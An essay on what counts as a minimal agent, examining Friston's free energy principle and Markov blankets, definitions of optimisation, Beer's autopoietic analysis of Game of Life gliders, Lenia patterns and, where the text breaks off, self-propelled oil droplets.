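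The argument begins with a steady state. If one watches a system for long enough, the proportion of time it spends in each state may settle to a fixed value. Friston calls such a system ergodic, and these proportions give the long-run probability of each state. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) requires a non-equilibrium steady state, which a system can maintain only with a constant influx of energy. A boulder needs no such supply, so this version would exclude it. But the 2013 argument requires only settled probabilities, and Friston, Da Costa and colleagues drop the steady-state assumption in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) by working with the probabilities of whole paths through time.

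Friston next introduces the Markov blanket, a set of states that separates a system's inside from its outside. Given the blanket's state, the inside provides no further information about the outside. He divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside influences but the inside does not, and active states, which the inside influences but the outside does not. He suggests that in a cell, the surface membrane supplies the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it supply the active ones. He thinks blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces act only at short range. His exception is a candle flame, because the gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern there almost at once.

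Each state of the blanket corresponds to an average internal state and to a probability distribution over the states outside. We can therefore pair the two and treat the average internal state as encoding the distribution, which lets us describe a statistical relationship as inference.

Last comes surprise, the negative logarithm of a state's probability, which is low for states the system is often in and high for rare ones. Apart from random jolts and some circling, a system with a steady state drifts towards its more probable states, so it looks as if it is reducing its surprise. Free energy adds a penalty for bad beliefs:

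F = −ln p(blanket, inside) + D(q, p)

Here q is the belief one reads off the internal state, p is the actual distribution of outside states given the blanket and internal states, and D measures how far q is from p. D is never negative, so the free energy F is never less than surprise. A system that keeps F low has accurate beliefs and stays in its usual states. Friston concludes that it will appear to model its world and act on it, and he connects this with Conant and Ashby's theorem. He also calls such a system autopoietic because its states stay within bounds, though Maturana and Varela also required self-production.

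### Three atoms in a row

Suppose the boulder is pressed into the soil, and take three atoms in a line: one in the soil, one at the boulder's surface and one just inside. Let e, b and i be their displacements from their resting places. Springs of equal strength join neighbouring atoms, another spring ties the soil atom to its place in the ground, and heat jostles all three equally. In suitable units,

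de/dt = −e + (b − e) + noise

db/dt = (e − b) + (i − b) + noise

di/dt = (b − i) + noise

and the long-run probability of any arrangement is proportional to

exp(−½[e² + (e − b)² + (b − i)²])

The soil atom and the inner atom have no spring between them, but their displacements correlate at about 0.58. The correlation vanishes once b is fixed, because no term in the formula contains both e and i. The surface atom is therefore a Markov blanket in the statistical sense. For a fixed b, the inner atom's displacement averages b and the soil atom's averages b/2 with a variance of ½, which gives the following pairing:

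| Surface atom | Average inner atom | "Belief" about the soil atom |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | near −1, give or take 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | near 0, give or take 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 | near 1, give or take 0.7 |

A belief here is an entry in the right-hand column. Friston and colleagues say they use the word in a technical sense, for a probability distribution over external variables. Nothing in the boulder uses the distribution. It corresponds to the inner atom's average position rather than its position at a given moment, which is outside the range from 1 to 3 about a third of the time when the surface atom is at 2.

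The surprise of the surface and inner atoms together is ½(i − b)² + ¼b², plus a constant. Its slope with respect to i is i − b, and the inner atom's drift is exactly the negative of that slope. So "the inner atom reduces its surprise" and "a spring pulls the inner atom back towards the surface" describe the same motion. By the same pairing, the soil atom's average position corresponds to a distribution over the boulder's interior, so the soil has beliefs about the boulder too, much as the belief map of Virgo and colleagues could give a room beliefs about its thermostat.

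### Whether the mathematics holds

Friston's works define blankets sometimes by which states influence which, and sometimes by statistical independence in the steady state. The surface atom meets the second definition but fails the first, because both of its neighbours push it, which makes it neither sensory nor active. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) noticed the two definitions in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* and proved that neither implies the other.

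Biehl and colleagues then granted both conditions and examined the step that introduces beliefs. Friston's 2013 lemma states that one can always find a belief q, depending only on the internal state, whose free energy describes how the internal and active states move. They gave a counterexample, and showed that even where the lemma holds, it doesn't make the beliefs correct. Friston had inferred that the belief and the true distribution are equal because the lemma requires the mismatch D between them to have zero slope.

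In the three-atom example, if the inner atom permanently "believes" that the soil atom is near 5, the mismatch varies with b but not with i, so it adds nothing to the slope that drives the inner atom. Free energy then predicts the inner atom's drift perfectly, even though the belief is almost always badly wrong.

Some later versions avoid part of the trouble by assuming that certain circulating flows are absent. Biehl and colleagues found that this assumption, combined with the original pattern of influences, puts the states in a chain where the sensory states no longer act directly on the inside, so it is doubtful that they sense anything for it. Biehl and colleagues do not dismiss the general ideas, and they leave open whether the formal problems can be repaired.

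A reply, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), restates the argument using the expected internal state for each state of the blanket. The table above uses this version, and it works for the three atoms, but only by definition. The belief is the true distribution of the outside given the blanket, under another description, so it can't be mistaken. Extending the table to the inner atom's actual position would allow for error. If the surface atom is at 2 and a jolt moves the inner atom to 3, the boulder would "believe" that the soil atom is near 1.5 when the correct estimate is 1. But then every random movement caused by heat in a rock would count as a small mistake about the soil, and it is hard to see what anyone learns from that description.

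### How common blankets are, and where they lie

Even if the lemma were sound, it would apply only to systems that have blankets. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined whether weakly coupled linear systems with noise have them. According to Pearson's summary of their finding in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), blankets are not generic in such systems and need a special, sparse pattern of connections. *On Bayesian mechanics* answers that sparse connections are normal in physics. For a broad class of sparsely coupled systems, the probability of at least an approximate blanket tends to one as the number of dimensions grows.

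The two results are compatible, but a blanket somewhere in a large system need not lie at what anyone would call the edge of an object. In a row of a hundred atoms, nearly every atom screens what lies to its left from what lies to its right. The atom at the boulder's surface does this no better than one in the middle of the boulder or one a metre down in the soil.

Bruineberg and colleagues (2022), whose argument Pearson also summarises, trace the difficulty to the history of the term "Markov blanket". It comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic networks, where a blanket is a property of a model. In a forecaster's network, for example, the river's level may screen a town's flooding from the rainfall upstream, so that anyone who knows the level can ignore the rain. This doesn't make the river's level a physical boundary of the town. Friston's blankets, however,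 are supposed to be physical boundaries that channel influence, and Bruineberg and colleagues object that the literature conflates the two notions. Raja and colleagues (2021) make a related complaint, that one can impose a blanket on almost any system after the fact and then redescribe whatever the system does as inference.

Friston and colleagues start from a probabilistic description of a system and argue that, from this description alone, only conditional independence can separate a thing from its boundary. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, accept that an organism's Markov blanket need not coincide with its skin and may include parts of its surroundings. This is consistent, but it makes the thing's identity depend on which variables somebody chose to describe, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues wanted an individual's identity to be its own.

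Pearson tested this in October 2026 with a simulation of two chemicals that react and diffuse across a surface. One of them gathers into spots, which feed on the other, grow, divide, compete and die. These spots look like good candidates for things with blankets. Across about 96,000 observations of spots, Pearson compared the concentration in a spot's core with that in a ring just outside, and found that the two shared 0.075 nats of information. If the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge were a blanket, knowing the flow should have brought this figure close to zero, but it rose to 0.130.

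Pearson's explanation is that the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so knowing the flow ties the inside to the outside. Similarly, if two sisters are known to differ in height by ten centimetres, measuring one gives the height of the other. Knowing the concentrations at the edge instead of the flow reduced the dependence by only about a fifth. Using a band of the surrounding fluid about as thick as a spot's radius reduced it almost to zero, and a thinner band did the same for patches without a spot. Screening is therefore a property of the fluid, as it is of the row of atoms.

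The test covers one chemical system at single moments, and its equations contain no noise, whereas Friston's construction assumes some. It does undermine the use of a fitted free energy as evidence of inference. Pearson also fitted a free energy to the spots, and it rose before each division and fell afterwards, as one might expect of an organism whose beliefs about its surroundings became less accurate and then improved. But the equations governing the chemicals contain no beliefs, and a much cruder measure, of how far each spot's shape departed from the average, followed nearly the same curve.

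### Inert things, active things and the current claim

Friston and colleagues, who defend the principle, have qualified what it implies about things like boulders. They call anything with an inside and a blanket a "particle", and distinguish inert particles, which have no active states, from active ones. The inside of an inert particle can't affect its blanket, so nobody outside could observe whether it infers anything. Their example is the interior of a black hole. They restrict claims about minds to active particles, which they say rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. Even for active particles, they claim only that the inside looks as if it is inferring.

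This doesn't clearly exclude the boulder. A boulder heated by the sun warms the ground after dark, so its inside affects its surroundings. It has active states in the strict sense if its inside influences some surface states that the outside doesn't. That depends on fine detail and has little to do with whether the boulder does anything. Friston and colleagues reserve apparent agency for a narrower class of "strange" particles, whose active states influence the inside only through sensory states, so that they appear to infer their own actions.

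Kirchhoff and colleagues concede that the formulation covers coupled pendulums, which few people would call autonomous. They distinguish "mere" active inference, which anything with a blanket performs, from "adaptive" active inference, in which an organism changes how it is coupled to its environment. Such changes are close to the modulation that Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent. Kirchhoff and colleagues also deny that having a blanket means having an internal representation. A fish is a model of its surroundings in the sense that its body reflects the properties of water, and this does not require the fish to contain a model.

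In 2025, *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* repeated the general claim that anything that physically exists looks as if it infers the properties of its environment. Other work now uses the mathematics without making this claim. *A Matter of Time* (2026) uses Markov blankets in a theory of agency, but treats them as redescriptions of an organisation that one has to establish by other means, and denies that having a blanket makes a system alive or an agent.

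The more systems an "as if" description fits, the less it tells us about any of them. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider an observer who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs and looks for an imagined world and a goal that would make those responses the best possible. They prove that every system has at least one such reading, though it may be trivial. For a boulder, the observer can imagine a world in which the boulder succeeds whatever it does. Since the boulder always does the same thing, their results also guarantee a reading on which lying still is the only right response. So an observer can treat a boulder as a rational agent without contradiction, but this tells us nothing about boulders, because every system can be treated this way.

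### Whether a rock optimises anything

The same worry arises about goals, even without probability theory. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan argues that a system doesn't necessarily optimise a quantity just because the quantity would be much lower if the system were absent or acted randomly. By that definition, a screwed-on bottle cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle, because it keeps water in far more reliably than no cap or a loose one. But the cap is only a rigid object that somebody else designed for the purpose. Likewise, Filan's bank balance would be much lower without a working liver, but the liver isn't trying to make money.

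The definition also leaves out systems it should include, as Filan later pointed out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. If a second thermostat stands by to take over when the first one fails, removing the first would not change the room's temperature. The definition therefore excludes the first thermostat, even though it is the one controlling the temperature.

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system by how the whole system moves. It tends to evolve from any of a wide range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and it keeps doing so if something disturbs it on the way. It doesn't need a separate part that does the optimising. Flint counts a ball in a valley, which rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside and returns there after a push, but not a satellite,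 which stays in its new orbit after a push.

A tree also counts. It grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and it may send up a new trunk if cut off at the base. Unlike a robot moving a vase, it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A tiny change to the robot's memory would give it a different target, but no tiny change would make the ball settle halfway up the slope. The tree lies in between, because changing its target would mean altering the genes in all its cells. Flint suggests that being able to change a system's target with a tiny change may point towards something like an agent.

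The bottle cap fails Flint's test. The water just stays inside the bottle, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. Flint treats a rock on a beach the same way. Its molecules tend to stay bound together, but they don't converge on that arrangement from a wide range of others, such as a heap of gravel.

| System | Converges from many states on few? | Recovers from a disturbance? | Optimising system? | Needs its own activity to last? |
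|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder | No | No | No | No |
| Capped bottle of water | No | No | No | No |
| Ball in a bowl | Yes | Yes | Yes, weakly | No |
| Tree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

How the boulder is classified depends on what one measures. If it is tapped with a hammer, it rings briefly and its atoms settle back where they were, as the three atoms in a row do. If it is warmed, it returns to the temperature of the field. In these respects it has a basin and a smaller target, so it is a weak optimising system. Flint can accept this because the definition allows for degrees, and a boulder recovers from very few kinds of disturbance. But there is no agreed point at which the basin becomes wide enough or the target small enough to matter.

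Filan wanted a definition that refers to a system's internal workings, so that one could recognise an optimiser without running it. In a later review of the bottle-cap post, Filan calls agency a mechanical fact about how a system works and reports knowing of no such definition. Flint's definition describes only what the whole system tends to do.

### Stability and self-maintenance

Flint's definition puts the ball and the tree in one class, and so does the free energy principle if it applies to both. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, quotes W. Ross Ashby's similar view that every machine "selects" as it goes to equilibrium, even a pendulum coming to hang vertically, and that interesting cases differ from trivial ones only in scale. Nave argues that this leaves out a difference in kind. If stability under disturbance is all there is to agency, we must either treat all talk of goals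 as a convenient fiction or extend it to pendulums.

Nave's example is the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which holds the network at 400 kilovolts by forecasting demand, changing prices and calling on reserve power stations. It is far better at regulation than any bacterium. It also depends partly on its own success, because it runs on electricity and would stop in a long blackout. But its copper wires and silicon chips would still be there, and it would start working again when the power came back. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane break down unless metabolism keeps replacing them, so a bacterium left without energy for long enough cannot restart.

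The control centre also poses a problem for Kirchhoff and colleagues. It seems to perform adaptive inference, because it changes how it is coupled to its environment every time it calls up a power station, but it doesn't produce itself.

Self-maintenance therefore differs from stability in what happens when activity stops. A ball at rest in a bowl stays where it is, but a tree whose activity stops dies and rots. This precariousness is not necessarily related to how long something lasts or how well it resists a push. The boulder will outlast the tree by thousands of years without doing anything to keep itself going. The candle flame keeps itself going while it burns, although it lasts only an evening, goes out in a draught and, by Friston's own account, has no Markov blanket.

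## A glider in the Game of Life: a pattern that renews itself

A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid of a computer simulation called the Game of Life. It is nearly possible to list everything that might happen to a glider and check which of those things would destroy it. Nobody can do this for a candle flame, which also maintains itself. Since 2004, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer has used gliders to work out in full what Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis implies about one very simple case.

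### The rules, and a pattern that moves

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life in 1970. It has no players. It consists of a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All the cells change together, one step at a time. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) gives the rules as deaths, survivals and births:

- An on-cell with fewer than two or more than three on-neighbours turns off.
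- An on-cell with two or three on-neighbours stays on.
- An off-cell with exactly three on-neighbours turns on.

Any other off-cell stays off. A glider has five on-cells, shown here as O, and in an otherwise empty grid it changes like this:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
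O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

At every step, two cells turn off, two turn on and three stay on. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. Only one of the five starting cells is on at that point, and after eight steps none of them is. The cells themselves never move. Since the glider is still crossing the grid at step 8, it can't be those first five cells, and it is better to think of it as a process that passes through different cells.

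One then needs a rule for when gliders at successive steps are the same glider. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer counts them as the same if the later one lies entirely within the area that the earlier one could have influenced in a single step.

### Why the off-cells belong to the glider

In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), Beer began to examine the glider as a self-producing system. He treated Conway's rules as a simple physics that gives rise to a simple chemistry. Each process in this chemistry takes a cell and its eight neighbours as ingredients and produces the cell's next state, either turning the cell on or off or keeping it on or off.

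One process enables another if it produces one of the other's ingredients. In the drawing, the leftmost cell of the second row turns on at step 1 because three of its neighbours were on at step 0. It stays on for only one step, but it is one of the three neighbours that then turn on the cell below it. Over the glider's full cycle, such links form a closed network in which the processes keep supplying one another's ingredients, as Maturana and Varela's definition of self-production requires.

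Their definition also requires a boundary that the system produces itself. Beer takes this to be the 17 off-cells that touch the glider's five on-cells, and counts them as part of the glider, which makes 22 cells in total. What happens to an on-cell depends on all eight of its neighbours, so the five on-cells can continue the cycle only if the right cells around them are off. Influence spreads by only one cell per step, so nothing outside can affect the on-cells without first affecting this layer. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, compare the layer to a membrane.

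A glider has two forms, which Beer calls the wedge (steps 0, 2 and 4 in the drawing) and the rocket (steps 1 and 3). Each can point in four directions and has a mirror image, so there are 16 possible configurations.

### Sixteen million disturbances

In 2014 Beer tested how a glider responds to every possible arrangement of the cells immediately around it. The glider occupies 22 cells, and 24 cells surround it. Each of the 24 can be on or off, which gives 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible disturbances. Beer applied all of them to both forms of the glider, leaving the rest of the grid empty, and checked whether there was still a glider one step later. The disturbances were lethal to the wedge in 99.57% of cases and to the rocket in 99.87%.

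A single stray cell can disrupt a glider. Suppose there is an extra on-cell at step 0, two rows below the middle of the glider's bottom row. The off-cell between them was about to turn on because it had three on-neighbours. Now it has four and stays off, while the off-cells to its left and right have three each and turn on. The resulting six on-cells do not form a glider. But if the stray cell is two rows above the glider's top cell instead, it turns off because it has no on-neighbours, and the glider moves on as usual.

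The disturbances that a glider survives fall into six classes, which Beer named after colours:

| Form | Class | Number of disturbances | What happens to the glider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | Black | 8,320 | It takes its normal next step |
| Wedge | Blue | 21,112 | It keeps its direction but skips to another stage of its cycle |
| Wedge | Brown | 8,192 | It reverses direction |
| Wedge | Orange | 34,816 | It reverses direction and ends up in a different orientation from brown |
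| Rocket | Grey | 15,456 | It takes its normal next step |
| Rocket | Green | 7,040 | It turns through a right angle |

Most of these escapes are brief. Of the 72,440 disturbances that leave a wedge intact after one step, only 4,458 leave a glider after two steps, and only 2,241 leave one after more than ten. The debris around the glider keeps changing by the same rules, and the glider causes some of those changes. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) tracked how a glider and its surroundings affect each other in very small grids, and derived every possible "life" that a glider could have there.

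The percentages describe how little disturbance a glider can withstand, but they are not a typical death rate. They count every arrangement of the 24 cells equally, so on average half of those cells are on. A random grid usually thins out until about 3% of its cells are on, and in an otherwise empty grid a glider lasts for ever.

Crowded grids are as dangerous to gliders as the test suggests. If each cell is on with probability p, the expected number of gliders per cell is 16p⁵(1 − p)¹⁷, because a glider has 16 configurations, each with five on-cells and 17 off-cells. This is highest when p is 5/22, and a grid of 100 by 100 cells then contains about 1.2 gliders on average by chance. Beer found that nearly all such gliders disintegrate at the first step. Other patterns turn into gliders, and the number of gliders peaks after about 60 steps before slowly falling.

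### What a glider can "know"

Maturana and Varela define a system's "cognitive domain" as the set of interactions it can undergo without losing its identity. On their view, a system knows something about its surroundings if it changes in response to them and continues to exist. In this sense, a glider can't know the 16,683,428 arrangements that destroy both of its forms. It can know the other 93,788 only by class, because it ends up in the same state whichever arrangement in a class it meets.

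Beer compares the six classes to an Umwelt, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as an animal's own senses and responses divide it up. The classes don't correspond to anything a person would pick out, such as food or obstacles. Beer suggests that there are only four classes as seen from within the glider, because black, brown and orange disturbances all turn a wedge into a rocket and differ only in the rocket's orientation, which nothing in the glider registers.

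This is an unusual use of "know" and "cognitive". In *Biological Organisation and Viability*, a thesis supervised by Beer, Gaul (2025) keeps the vocabulary but allows others to use "cognition" more strictly. Gaul's main point is that a system's organisation determines both how it can behave and which differences in its surroundings affect it.

A glider's state carries information about its past. When Beer disturbed a wedge once and then left the grid alone, the glider's later state showed exactly which classes of disturbance it had undergone. But a billiard ball's path also carries information about how the last ball hit it. For Ramsey, a state is a representation only if it functions by standing in for something, and the glider has no mechanism that uses its direction of travel as a record of what happened. The glider also can't misclassify anything, because an arrangement belongs to the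 blue class only if it has the blue effect.

The belief map of Virgo and colleagues would give a glider only uninteresting beliefs. In an otherwise empty grid, every stage of the glider's cycle goes with the same belief, that the surroundings are empty, as in the doorstop example. People can also use gliders as signals, and *Biological arrow of time* describes them as transferring information across the grid while collisions between them process it. But if an engineer decides that a glider stands for a 1 and a gap for a 0, that meaning comes from the engineer.

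### Limits imposed and limits derived

Most computer models of living cells include a rule for death chosen by the modeller. McShaffrey and colleagues mention a detailed simulation of the bacterium *E. coli* under attack by antibiotics, in which a bacterium dies once the hole in its wall exceeds a certain size. The program then stops treating the bacterium as alive, whether or not anything in it has fallen apart.

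*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) distinguishes extrinsic limits on viability, which an observer imposes, from intrinsic limits, which follow from how a system produces itself. A system can have intrinsic limits only if it is made of something it can decay into. A glider meets this condition because the grid keeps updating by the same rules after the pattern breaks up.

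Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, divide precariousness into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and use a glider to illustrate all three. Systemic fragility is the possibility that the whole will disintegrate. Processual fragility means that each process can't continue without the others. Gaul thinks this needs emphasis because the original definition of autopoiesis includes trivial networks whose processes would run equally well alone. Thermodynamic fragility is harder to find in the Game of Life, which has no energy. The nearest equivalent is perhaps that on-cells tend to disappear unless the right number of their neighbours are on.

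Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul derived the glider's limits in four stages.

1. They listed the glider's processes, leaving the state of any cell outside the glider open. There are 352 processes, 22 for each of the 16 configurations, and 5,912 links by which one process enables another. Thirty-two of the processes enable nothing further. Their products are a kind of waste that the glider leaves behind as it moves.
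2. They recovered the glider's shape from these links. Each process fixes how nine cells lie relative to one another, so an algorithm can fit the processes together like the pieces of a jigsaw, and the result is the 16 configurations.
3. They merged all the links between any two configurations into a single arrow. The arrows show every change that a glider can survive, and they match what Beer had found in 2014 by trying every disturbance.
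4. They sorted the possible surroundings into those that lead to one of these changes and those that destroy the glider.

The last stage has to include a second ring of 32 cells. A moving glider enters cells that were previously outside it, and what those cells do next depends partly on the cells beyond them. The glider and the two rings together have 78 cells. The viability region is the set of all arrangements of these cells with a glider in the middle. Its interior, where the glider survives the next step, contains 183,360,743,800,832 arrangements. Its boundary, where the glider is about to disintegrate, contains 143,876,619,822,432,256. The proportion that survives is therefore

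183,360,743,800,832 / (183,360,743,800,832 + 143,876,619,822,432,256) ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. The average for the two forms in 2014 was 0.28%. One would expect a lower figure here, because in the earlier test everything beyond the first ring was off.

Beer and colleagues know of no one who had previously derived the viability limits of such an individual from its own organisation. They concede that the result still depends partly on the observer, because they count any disruption as the end of the glider, even if the pattern would re-form immediately.

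The choice matters for some patterns. A block is a square of four on-cells, each with three on-neighbours, and it never changes. If one cell is switched off, the other three still have two on-neighbours each and stay on, while the switched-off cell has three and turns on again. A strict observer would say the block ended and a new one appeared in the same place, while a more lenient observer would say it healed. In *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata*, Gaul notes the same problem with larger blocks and regards the permitted "recovery time" as somewhat arbitrary.

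### Whether danger has to be sensed

The glider can reasonably be called an individual with a real boundary between existing and not existing. It lacks adaptivity, Di Paolo's term for detecting an approach to this boundary and acting to avoid crossing it. A glider heading for a block goes through the same steps as it would in open space until it is almost touching the block. The turns it makes when disturbed do not usually save it either, since only about 6% of the disturbances that a wedge survives for one step leave a glider after two steps.

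Beer and colleagues agree that the glider cannot sense its viability limits. Its present state and the first ring affect what it does, but the second ring also helps determine whether it survives, and the glider has no access to it. They contrast this with Di Paolo's account, in which agents sense their viability limits and respond to them. They also cite work on simulated cells that behave adaptively without sensing their limits, or by sensing only something that tends to accompany danger.

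Di Paolo can accept much of this. His definition requires a system to distinguish drifting towards its viability limits from drifting away from them, and an indirect sign is enough for that. An animal shivers because its nerves respond to cold, not because they measure how close it is to dying. The glider has viability limits but can't sense them, which is a reason to treat having limits and sensing them as separate ideas, as Di Paolo does.

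Another difficulty is that a glider cannot recover once it reaches the boundary of its viability region, because the boundary consists of exactly those arrangements that destroy it at the next step. By contrast, a system can reach a limit imposed by a modeller, such as a minimum temperature, and then recover. One could call a glider "close" to the boundary if it has only a few steps left, but this would only restate its remaining lifetime.

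Gaul builds a more general objection on this. The viability region already takes into account everything a system can do, including any regulation. A system therefore never changes its course relative to its limits. If it survives, it was on a course to survival from the start. To say that it rescued itself, an observer has to divide it into a regulator and the rest, and work out what would have happened to the rest without the regulator. Gaul thinks this division serves the observer's explanation and has no place in an account of the system's own viability.

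But the same reasoning applies to a shivering animal, and there the division is informative. A physiologist can compare the animal with one whose muscles a drug has paralysed and see that shivering keeps the first one warm. A glider has no part that could be removed or disabled in a similar test, because none of its parts does anything to counter a threat. Adaptivity may be an observer's description, but it fits the animal and not the glider because of how they work.

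In 2014, Beer had questioned the need for adaptivity on different grounds. Di Paolo had objected that autopoiesis only separates existing from not existing. Beer replied that even a glider makes finer distinctions, because the disturbances it survives leave it in different states that are not equally robust. A wedge can survive about three times as many disturbances as a rocket. According to Beer, such differences implicitly amount to different valuations of the glider's situation. This seems too generous. A wooden house is safer from fire in a wet summer than in a dry one, but that doesn't mean the house values rain. An undisturbed glider alternates between wedge and rocket. A blue disturbance can keep it a wedge for another step, but nothing in the glider makes this more likely when a rocket would be in danger.

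Gaul prefers to derive value from behaviour. On this view, low levels of nutrients are bad for *E. coli* because the bacterium avoids them. Nothing is bad for a glider by that test, not even its own destruction, because a glider avoids nothing. If we instead derive the norm from precariousness, as Barandiaran and colleagues do, a glider's encounters can go well or badly, but it still doesn't follow that the glider acts. Gaul concedes that autopoiesis alone is not enough for interactional asymmetry, and suggests that a system has more of it the more its internal state determines how it interacts with its surroundings. A glider's internal state is little more than its stage in a fixed cycle. Its motion changes what it encounters next, but so does the motion of a stone rolling downhill.

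### Whether anything in the grid is produced

Some theorists would object earlier, to the claim that a glider produces itself. Gaul reports that Maturana held that autopoiesis can exist only among molecules. A cell in a grid is a permanent location, so "producing" an on-cell only changes its state and uses up no material. An organism, by contrast, has to obtain smaller molecules to assemble an enzyme. Molecules also move about, and a living cell can keep them for later, whereas in the grid the product of one step stays where it is and becomes an ingredient at the next. Gaul regards these differences as peculiarities of this artificial chemistry.

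The comparison with a membrane is also weaker than it seems, because a membrane keeps a biological cell's contents from drifting away and nothing in the grid can drift. The glider's off-cells differ from those of empty space only in being next to on-cells.

The standard is also very easy to meet. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports that Beer also found the block and the blinker, a row of three on-cells that flips between horizontal and vertical, to be autopoietic. It adds that Beer seems to believe the same of every pattern that stays still, repeats itself or travels. A block never changes, but unlike a boulder it meets the test, because each of its four on-cells would turn off at the next step without the other three. Conway's rules make every on-cell depend on its neighbours in this way, so any lasting pattern must consist of cells that keep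 one another going. Nearly any lasting pattern in the Game of Life is therefore autopoietic, whereas autopoiesis among molecules is rare and difficult to achieve.

Beer calls the glider a toy model and reserves the word "living" for autopoietic systems in the physical world, which answers the charge that he confuses gliders with organisms. But if autopoiesis is purely a matter of organisation, as Maturana and Varela's definition suggests, then a block is autopoietic. If a system must also obtain materials and energy to go on producing itself, the definition should include that requirement.

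### Larger neighbourhoods and continuous worlds

Another test of Beer's reading is whether it works in less artificial settings. Gaul has extended it to Larger than Life, a family of automata in which a cell's next state depends on every cell within a chosen distance. One of these automata, Bosco's rule, uses neighbourhoods of 121 cells, including the central cell. An off-cell turns on if between 34 and 45 cells in its neighbourhood are on, and an on-cell stays on if between 33 and 57 are. This rule supports six-by-six blocks of cells and "bugs" that travel as gliders do.

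As the cells shrink while the neighbourhood keeps its size, the limit is RealLife, where space is continuous but time still advances in steps. The proportion of an area that is on matters there, but a single point does not, and a pattern involves infinitely many processes. Gaul still derived viability limits for some patterns in both Larger than Life and RealLife, and found evidence that the results for the first approach those for the second as the neighbourhoods grow.

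Lenia, which Bert Chan introduced in the late 2010s, makes space, time and cell states continuous. Its patterns look like microscopic animals, and Chan's catalogue has over 400 of them. Nobody has yet used Beer's method to derive their limits. Beer and colleagues explain that a continuous pattern has a continuum of processes instead of a list, and that it isn't clear what should replace the network of links. In November 2025 McShaffrey and colleagues said the method still could not handle Lenia. They hope to extend it to Lenia, then to simulated particles and reacting chemicals, and eventually to real cells.

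For some of these patterns, it is even unclear what maintains them. A computer approximates continuous equations by taking small steps, and smaller steps should give a better approximation. Davis (2024), in *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia*, describes a glider in a variant of Lenia that lasts for 100 updates with a time step of 0.2 but disappears sooner with a step of 0.26 or 0.17. Making the spatial grid too fine also destroys it. The pattern therefore depends on the coarseness of the simulation, and the equations alone would not sustain it. Davis counted a glider as persisting while its total "mass" stayed between 0.9 and 1.3 times its starting value, the kind of imposed limit that Beer and colleagues wanted to replace.

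Horibe, Suzuki and colleagues (2023) looked for adaptivity directly in *Exploring the Adaptive Behaviors of Particle Lenia*, using a version of Lenia made of moving particles. They let 200 particles settle, suddenly stretched the arrangement to twice its width, and let it settle again. Across 100 runs, there were three kinds of stable arrangement before the stretch, and afterwards all the runs converged on a single rotating one. They take the variety of stable arrangements and the fluctuations in energy as measures of adaptivity. But each particle simply moves in whatever direction lowers its energy, like a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl, so the recovery shows stability under disturbance without any detection of danger.

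Horibe and colleagues also mention a more promising case. In 2022, Hamon and others added obstacles that a Lenia pattern can't enter, and obtained patterns that change direction when they meet one. To count as adaptive, such a pattern would have to turn in response to some sign of the obstacle, in a situation where going straight would have destroyed it. Changing direction isn't enough, since a ball also does that when it hits a wall.

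## Oil droplets that move and simulated cells that steer by their metabolism

Chemists have made oil droplets that run on fuel, unlike anything in the Game of Life. The droplets cross a dish of water for minutes or hours, turn towards some conditions and away from others, and stop when their fuel is gone. Under a microscope they look much like microbes hunting for food. Whether they are very simple agents depends on what the movement does for the droplet, which is hard to determine. Simulated cells help with this question because their designers decide exactly what the movement responds to.

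### How a droplet moves

Where oil meets water, the surface is under tension, like a stretched rubber sheet. Soap and other surfactants lower this tension. If surfactant is spread unevenly, the parts of the surface with less of it have higher tension and pull the rest towards them. Physicists call this Marangoni flow. If you add a drop of washing-up liquid to a bowl of water sprinkled with pepper, this flow quickly carries the pepper to the edge.

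The best-known self-propelled droplet consists of nitrobenzene, an oily liquid, with oleic anhydride dissolved in it. The water around it is strongly alkaline, at about pH 12. Matthew Egbert's *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets* (2021) describes the chemistry, which works roughly like this:

1. At the droplet's surface, water splits the oleic anhydride into surfactant molecules.
2. By chance, this reaction runs a little faster on one side. That side gains more surfactant, so its tension drops.
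3. The surface flows away from the fast side towards the opposite side, dragging the neighbouring water with it. This drives the droplet forwards, with the fast side in front.
4. Inside the droplet the liquid circulates, and the circulation brings fresh anhydride to the surface.
5. The droplet leaves its waste behind, so the reaction stays faster at the front.

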